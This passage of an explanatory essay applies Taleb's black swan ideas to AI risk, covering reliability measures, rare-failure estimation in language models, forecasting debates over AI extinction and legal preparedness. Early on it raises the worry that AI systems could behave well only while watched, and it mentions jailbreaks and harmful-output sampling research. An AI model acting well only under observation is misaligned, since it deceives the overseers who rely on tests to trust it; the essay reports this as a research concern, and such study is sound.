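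The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions in which people will use the system, but black swans come from conditions missing from the trials. Taleb's turkey lived 1,000 days without harm, which by the same arithmetic would show about two and a half nines of reliability on the evening before its death. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during monitoring. They worry that future AI systems could likewise behave well only while people are watching, in which case more trials of the same kind would add little evidence of reliability.

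Nines also don't measure the size of a failure. Two systems with four nines each can do very different amounts of damage when they fail, and in Taleb's fourth quadrant the damage is what matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) assesses the severity of failures separately from their frequency. It also found that the overall reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had improved very little over 24 months of model releases, although their accuracy had risen more.

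### Noticing the unfamiliar

Hendrycks and Mazeika end with a list of twelve research problems. They put unknown unknowns and unexpected rare events under anomaly detection, which means recognising that something is unlike what the system has encountered before. A detector can then alert a person or switch the system to a cautious fallback, such as slowing a car down. The only entry under robustness is resistance to adversaries, who look for inputs that make a system fail, so black swan robustness has no entry of its own.

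Using a fallback suits Taleb's approach fairly well, since it works like a cap on a trader's losses. But the fallback has to be safe, and stopping a car on a motorway may be more dangerous than driving on.

Detectors can also miss anomalies. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large-scale images could not reliably recognise random noise as unusual if they had not seen it before. Operators also learn to ignore a detector that raises too many false alarms. And some disasters come without any anomaly to detect, as with the turkey whose last evening was like all the others. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend several layers of defence, along with older engineering principles such as giving a system no more permissions than it needs, which reduces the harm even from failures that no detector catches.

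### Black swans in a world that does not change

Most machine learning research on black swans assumes that they come from a changing environment. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) argues that they can also occur in an unchanging environment, because people misjudge it. The paper defines such a black swan as a combination of a situation and an action that has a small probability but that people believe is impossible, and whose outcome is worse than they believe.

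Their mathematics compares the real world with a person's distorted picture of it. One function distorts probabilities and another distorts values, based on psychologists' findings about how people judge gambles. In one example, a 1% risk of losing 1,000 costs 10 on average, yet most people would pay 15 to insure against it. A black swan requires the opposite error, such as treating the 1% risk as zero. Someone who made that error would refuse the same insurance at 5, half its fair price, and the loss would come as a complete surprise.

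Lee and colleagues prove that such distortions do no harm in the simplest cases. A person who makes a single choice between fixed rewards still picks the best one, because the distortion leaves the rewards in the same order. The same is true over many steps if the world has only two possible states. With three states and two steps, misjudged probabilities can lead to the wrong choice even if the person judges every reward correctly. The insurance decision is already this complicated, since the person first chooses and then has either paid the premium, lost 1,000 or lost nothing.

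Taleb's definition depends on what the observer knows, so it already allowed for black swans in an unchanging world. The main advance in Lee and colleagues' paper is therefore the mathematics. Its leading example is also doubtful. Lee and colleagues say that only investors' perception changed in the 72 hours before the bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. But a bank needs its lenders' confidence to stay in business, so a change in their perception changes the bank's real situation.

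A more practical problem is that people need better information to correct distorted beliefs. They can check their beliefs against a long record if one exists. The rarest events have no such record, and a person who wrongly believes that an event is impossible has no obvious reason to look for one.

### Learning from shocks

Jin and Lee (2025), two members of the same team, took up another of Taleb's ideas in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that AI systems should be antifragile, Taleb's word for things that improve under shocks, whereas robust things only withstand them. They object that developers test a system against a fixed set of problems before release, while users and attackers keep inventing new ones. Jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules, often appear within days of a new safeguard.

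One proposal is for developers to keep exposing systems to rare events after release, in simulations or on a small scale, and to use each failure to improve the system. Some existing practices come close to this. In Adversarial NLI, a test of language understanding, people write examples that fool a model, and developers use them to improve the next one.

In response to the objection that safety calls for caution rather than experiments, Jin and Lee say they would keep the traditional safeguards and allow only failures from which the system can recover. This is reasonable, but it means antifragility helps protect against ruin only if the small failures have causes similar to those of a ruinous one.

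Jin and Lee also formally define a black swan as a large gap between what the best possible plan would achieve in the real world and what the system's chosen plan achieves there. Suppose a system expects 100 points from its plan but gets 40. If the system rates the best plan at most 5 points below its own, and that rating is off by at most 10, the best plan is actually worth at least 85 points, so the gap is at least 45.

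This definition leaves out rarity, so a system that makes a costly mistake every day also has a large gap. The claim that black swans are inevitable also goes further than the theorem, which shows that it is possible to hold beliefs that lead to disaster in any world with at least three states and two steps, but not that every AI system holds such beliefs.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

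Other researchers try to measure failures that ordinary tests would almost never reveal. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often random inputs make small language models choose a particular next word or word fragment. They picked outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input. They then tested methods for estimating these probabilities, allowing each method only 65,536 runs.

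The most successful methods used importance sampling, which looks for inputs that produce the rare output, tests them more often, and then corrects the estimate for the extra testing. If the search makes an output 1,000 times as common, each occurrence is counted as a thousandth of an occurrence. Other methods fitted a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolated into its tail. These were less successful, but they work without finding an input that produces the rare output.

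Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The best of the earlier extrapolation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

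Parulekar and Liu's new method breaks a rare event into more common stages, much as a one-in-a-billion chance can be broken into nine successive one-in-ten chances. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on two of three models and tied with the best of them on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method that estimates too high performed better. Overestimating may be the better error for a catastrophic risk. In tuning, versions of the new method that assumed a normal distribution typically had about five times the error score of those that assumed fatter tails.

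In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied failures more serious than producing a single word, such as giving instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour in response to each prompt. The ten highest probabilities lie close to a straight line on a suitable scale, so they extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

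Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings for predicting the worst misuse prompt, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, including the harmless majority. This supports Taleb's preference for extreme value theory.

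Rare failures are easy to miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one response to each, but after 10,000 responses to each, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. By sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and correcting for the difference, they could estimate the probability of a harmful response with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

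### When the failure is new

Jones and colleagues assumed that later prompts would be of the same kinds as the test prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

A small test can miss an entire kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to fail, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none of them, but ten billion prompts in real use will contain about 100. If the model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on these rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can predict the failures. Even when a test includes the right kinds of input, extrapolating to rarer failures works only if the tail of the distribution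 keeps the same shape beyond the data. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a set of checks to run before trusting an estimate of that shape.

Schwarzer and Niekum responded by changing the model instead of the forecasting method, which is close to Taleb's advice to change the exposure. They trained models so that scores on a small sample would predict the worst scores in a large one. In one experiment, where a model had to keep a password secret, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also reduced the worst-case risk. But the large sample used in training has to include the rare kinds of input, so somebody must already have found or imagined them.

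All these methods need a score that someone has chosen in advance, such as the probability of an offensive word. They can therefore estimate the probability of grey swans, but not of a kind of failure that nobody has defined. They also mostly score one response at a time. In the Flash Crash, many of the individual trades may have looked ordinary, and a test that scored them separately would have missed the feedback between the programs.

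## Whether AI can be forecast: the dispute from 2023 to 2026

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb illustrates why inventions are hard to predict by imagining a Stone Age thinker who has to write a report on the future for the tribe's chief planner. A report that leaves out the wheel will miss nearly everything important, but anyone who can predict the wheel already knows what it looks like, and therefore how to build it. In the dispute over AI, some people use this kind of reasoning to dismiss predictions of disaster. Others reply that a technology nobody can predict is not safe.

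### The wheel and the atomic bomb

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, makes a similar argument in a video. People who expect AI to become smarter than humans by 2030 usually rely on recursive self-improvement, the idea that machines will build better machines, which will build better ones still. Hattiangadi objects that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than us, since anyone who could would already have built such a machine. She concludes that the fear of smarter-than-human AI has no rational basis.

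Olle Häggström replied in November 2026 with *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. He works at the same institute and has often quoted the wheel passage with approval, but he takes it as a call for humility. He argues that nothing in Hattiangadi's reasoning is specific to AI, so it would also justify dismissing every other technology that does not exist yet. Economists' growth forecasts would have no rational basis either, because they assume new technology. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of power from atoms "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, President Roosevelt should have ignored the August 1939 letter in which Einstein and Szilard told him about nuclear weapons, since nobody had built one.

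The reply defeats the argument as Hattiangadi states it, but the example benefits from hindsight, since many technologies that people confidently expected never arrived. The 1939 letter deserved attention because physicists had recently split the uranium nucleus, so they knew of a mechanism though they had no design for a bomb. For smarter-than-human AI, the equivalent question is how good the evidence is that recursive self-improvement would work. The argument from the wheel cannot settle that question either way, and Häggström refers his readers to technical research on it.

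### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw what printing would change when it began. He treated extinction as one distant possibility among many and favoured going ahead with AI. A commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* took Cowen's main point to be that civilisation depends on optimism about Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that can't be expressed as probabilities.

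Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), accused Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He compared AI to a huge alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what the ship was going to do. Alexander said people had already made this mistake when they treated their ignorance of when advanced AI would arrive as a reason to think it was far off.

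A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* gave a better version of Cowen's argument, reading him to mean that uncertainty counts against any particular risk. If thousands of futures are possible, each detailed story about the future is unlikely, including any in which AI kills everyone. However, many different stories end in extinction, so extinction can be likely even if each of those stories is unlikely.

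How likely an outcome seems depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who treats extinction and survival as the only two outcomes, and as equally likely, gets a 50% chance of extinction, while someone who lists extinction as one of a hundred equally likely outcomes gets 1%. Ignorance alone is therefore no reason to choose 50%, 1% or zero.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

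In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept in principle that a unique event can be given a probability. But they argue that governments must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, and that nobody can justify the existing numbers. An insurer can point to the records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on inventions and politics, for which no such theory exists. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ enormously.

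Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Over several months they estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. These were their probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

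| | Lower quarter of the group at or below | Median | Upper quarter of the group at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI experts** | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| **Superforecasters** | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor found that participants' reasons were mostly speculation, with no quantitative models behind them. Yet even the superforecasters' median, taken literally, means about 30 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. Whether either group's figure is meaningful therefore matters more for policy than the gap between them.

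Narayanan and Kapoor show why it is difficult to settle this by comparing forecasters' track records on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, showing that the first is better takes about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score, two common ways of grading forecasts.

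The numbers are this large partly because each forecaster's luck is separate. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. That is still about 250 times as many as superforecasters answered in four years of tournaments for American intelligence agencies. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure whether a probability is 0.01% or 1% may therefore find it safer to say 1%.

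Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons why the estimates may be too high. One is that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They leave aside reasons why the estimates may be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict what others do. The precautionary principle of ruin places that burden on the developers of a risky technology. Someone who accepts this principle can agree with them about every number and still reach the opposite conclusion about policy.

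Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for rare or unique events are useful and can inform policy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader pointed out in a comment below their essay, it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They also recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor developed their position into the view that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, and they argued for making society resilient to many kinds of failure.

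Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI milestones, because these can soon be checked against events. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters in the tournament had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and experts 8.6%. One surprise cannot show that a group is badly calibrated, but it counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts, at least on the speed of progress. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which also depends on whether people could control the systems they had built.

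### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Sometimes an expert calculates that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

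where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, so the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. If a second, independent argument reached the same figure, and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one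 in a million, and the total risk would fall to about two in a billion.

For AI, this matters most to people who say there is practically no risk. Someone who is 99% sure that superintelligent AI is impossible, but puts the risk of extinction at 5% if it is possible, should put the overall risk at 1 in 2,000. Doubts about the experts' median of 3% could raise or lower it. Anyone who uses the formula also has to guess a probability for the case in which the argument fails, because no model can provide that number, as Narayanan and Kapoor note.

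### How likely and how bad

Even an accurate probability can be a poor guide to the size of a loss. Taleb (2019) shows in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that in a power law with tail exponent α, losses above a high threshold average α/(α − 1) times the threshold. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a disaster that kills more than 1,000 people. If the exponent is 3, such disasters kill 1,500 people on average, so the expected number of deaths is 75. With the same 5% chance but an exponent of 1.1, they kill 11,000 on average, and the expected number is 550.

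Errors grow in the same way. In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb gives an example in which a small change in the tail exponent raises the probability of exceeding a threshold from 2% to 4% but multiplies the expected loss by 37. He also describes how Morgan Stanley correctly predicted a subprime mortgage crisis but prepared for only a small fall in the market, and lost billions when the fall was much larger.

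Taleb has used this point to argue against forecasting tournaments. In 2013 he wrote a paper with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous. Tetlock remembers the paper as describing their approaches as complementary, but Taleb says it said the opposite for fat-tailed quantities.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, say the forecasting tournaments were never meant to measure tail risks. The tournaments used questions that would soon be resolved, about events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely. They concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer. But they argue that people who call for precaution also rely on probabilities, even if they don't say so, because otherwise anyone could veto a technology by inventing a worst case. They add that skilled forecasters can be cautious with fewer false alarms. In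 their illustration, superforecasters who catch half of all real threats also raise the alarm over 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) remained unconvinced and asked what practical difference it would make to revise the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. It would probably make very little, but Tetlock and colleagues had already offered a better example. They asked what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 after learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 was 10% rather than 1%. A forecast that prompts preparation can be useful even without an estimate of the death toll.

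Taleb's point applies less to extinction, which either happens or does not. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so forecasters don't need a tail exponent to estimate the number of deaths. The size of the loss is uncertain only if future generations are also counted. The point applies fully to disasters with survivors, since "an AI catastrophe" could mean a thousand deaths or a billion. Extinction forecasts have a different weakness. In his working paper, Taleb accepts that people can become good at yes-or-no predictions when they quickly learn whether they were right, but nobody can get that kind of feedback about extinction.

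### Can a catastrophe that many people predicted be a black swan?

An AI catastrophe would be a grey swan for the experts who gave it a 12% chance, but it could still be a black swan for people who had ruled it out. Tetlock and colleagues place disasters on a scale from white through grey to black and call COVID-19 "only grayish", because textbooks contained warnings of such a pandemic 20 years earlier. Extinction also fits Taleb's definition badly because black swans look predictable in hindsight, and nobody would be left to look back.

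People can also foresee an event and still be surprised by its scale. Taleb notes that a few observers in the early 20th century saw that Europe's great powers might go to war, but virtually nobody expected the war to kill twenty million people. Someone who has worried about AI for years could likewise be surprised by how a disaster begins or how far it spreads. The disaster might therefore be a black swan even if the general possibility was a grey one.

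A grey swan can have stable, well-known properties and still be impossible to predict. Taleb, writing about pandemics, complained that readers of *The Black Swan* often miss this. Centuries of records show how deadly pandemics can be, but not when the next one will come. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so people who consider one possible cannot estimate its likely size from past cases, which Taleb and Cirillo were able to do for wars.

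### Preparing the law without reliable probabilities

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt asks what lawmakers should do in the meantime. He uses "black swan" more loosely than Taleb does, to mean large-scale harm to society from the widespread use of unsafe AI, such as the manipulation of public information or the failure of critical infrastructure. He argues that such harms are hard to predict because larger models can suddenly gain new abilities, and that companies have little incentive to prevent harms that fall on society as a whole. In his view, the regulations proposed at the time, including the European Union's AI Act, mainly addressed more immediate risks.

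Kolt sees an early warning in the experience of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Within days of ChatGPT's release in 2022, the site banned answers written by the chatbot because they looked reliable but were often wrong, and there were too many to check one by one. Stack Overflow could act without a forecast because the harm had already begun and a ban could limit it. Waiting for harm to appear is much less suitable for a power grid or a hospital system, where the first serious mistake may do most of the damage.

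Kolt therefore proposes "algorithmic preparedness", a set of five principles for regulation: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk. Regulators can apply some of these principles without reliable probabilities. A regulator who does not know which safeguard will work can require several that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and can test rules on a small scale before a crisis.

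Tetlock and colleagues point out that serious contingency planning quickly becomes very expensive, so governments must prioritise threats, which requires some judgement of how likely each one is. A rough ranking may be enough, though, and it is easier to defend than a claim that the risk of extinction is 3% rather than 0.38%.
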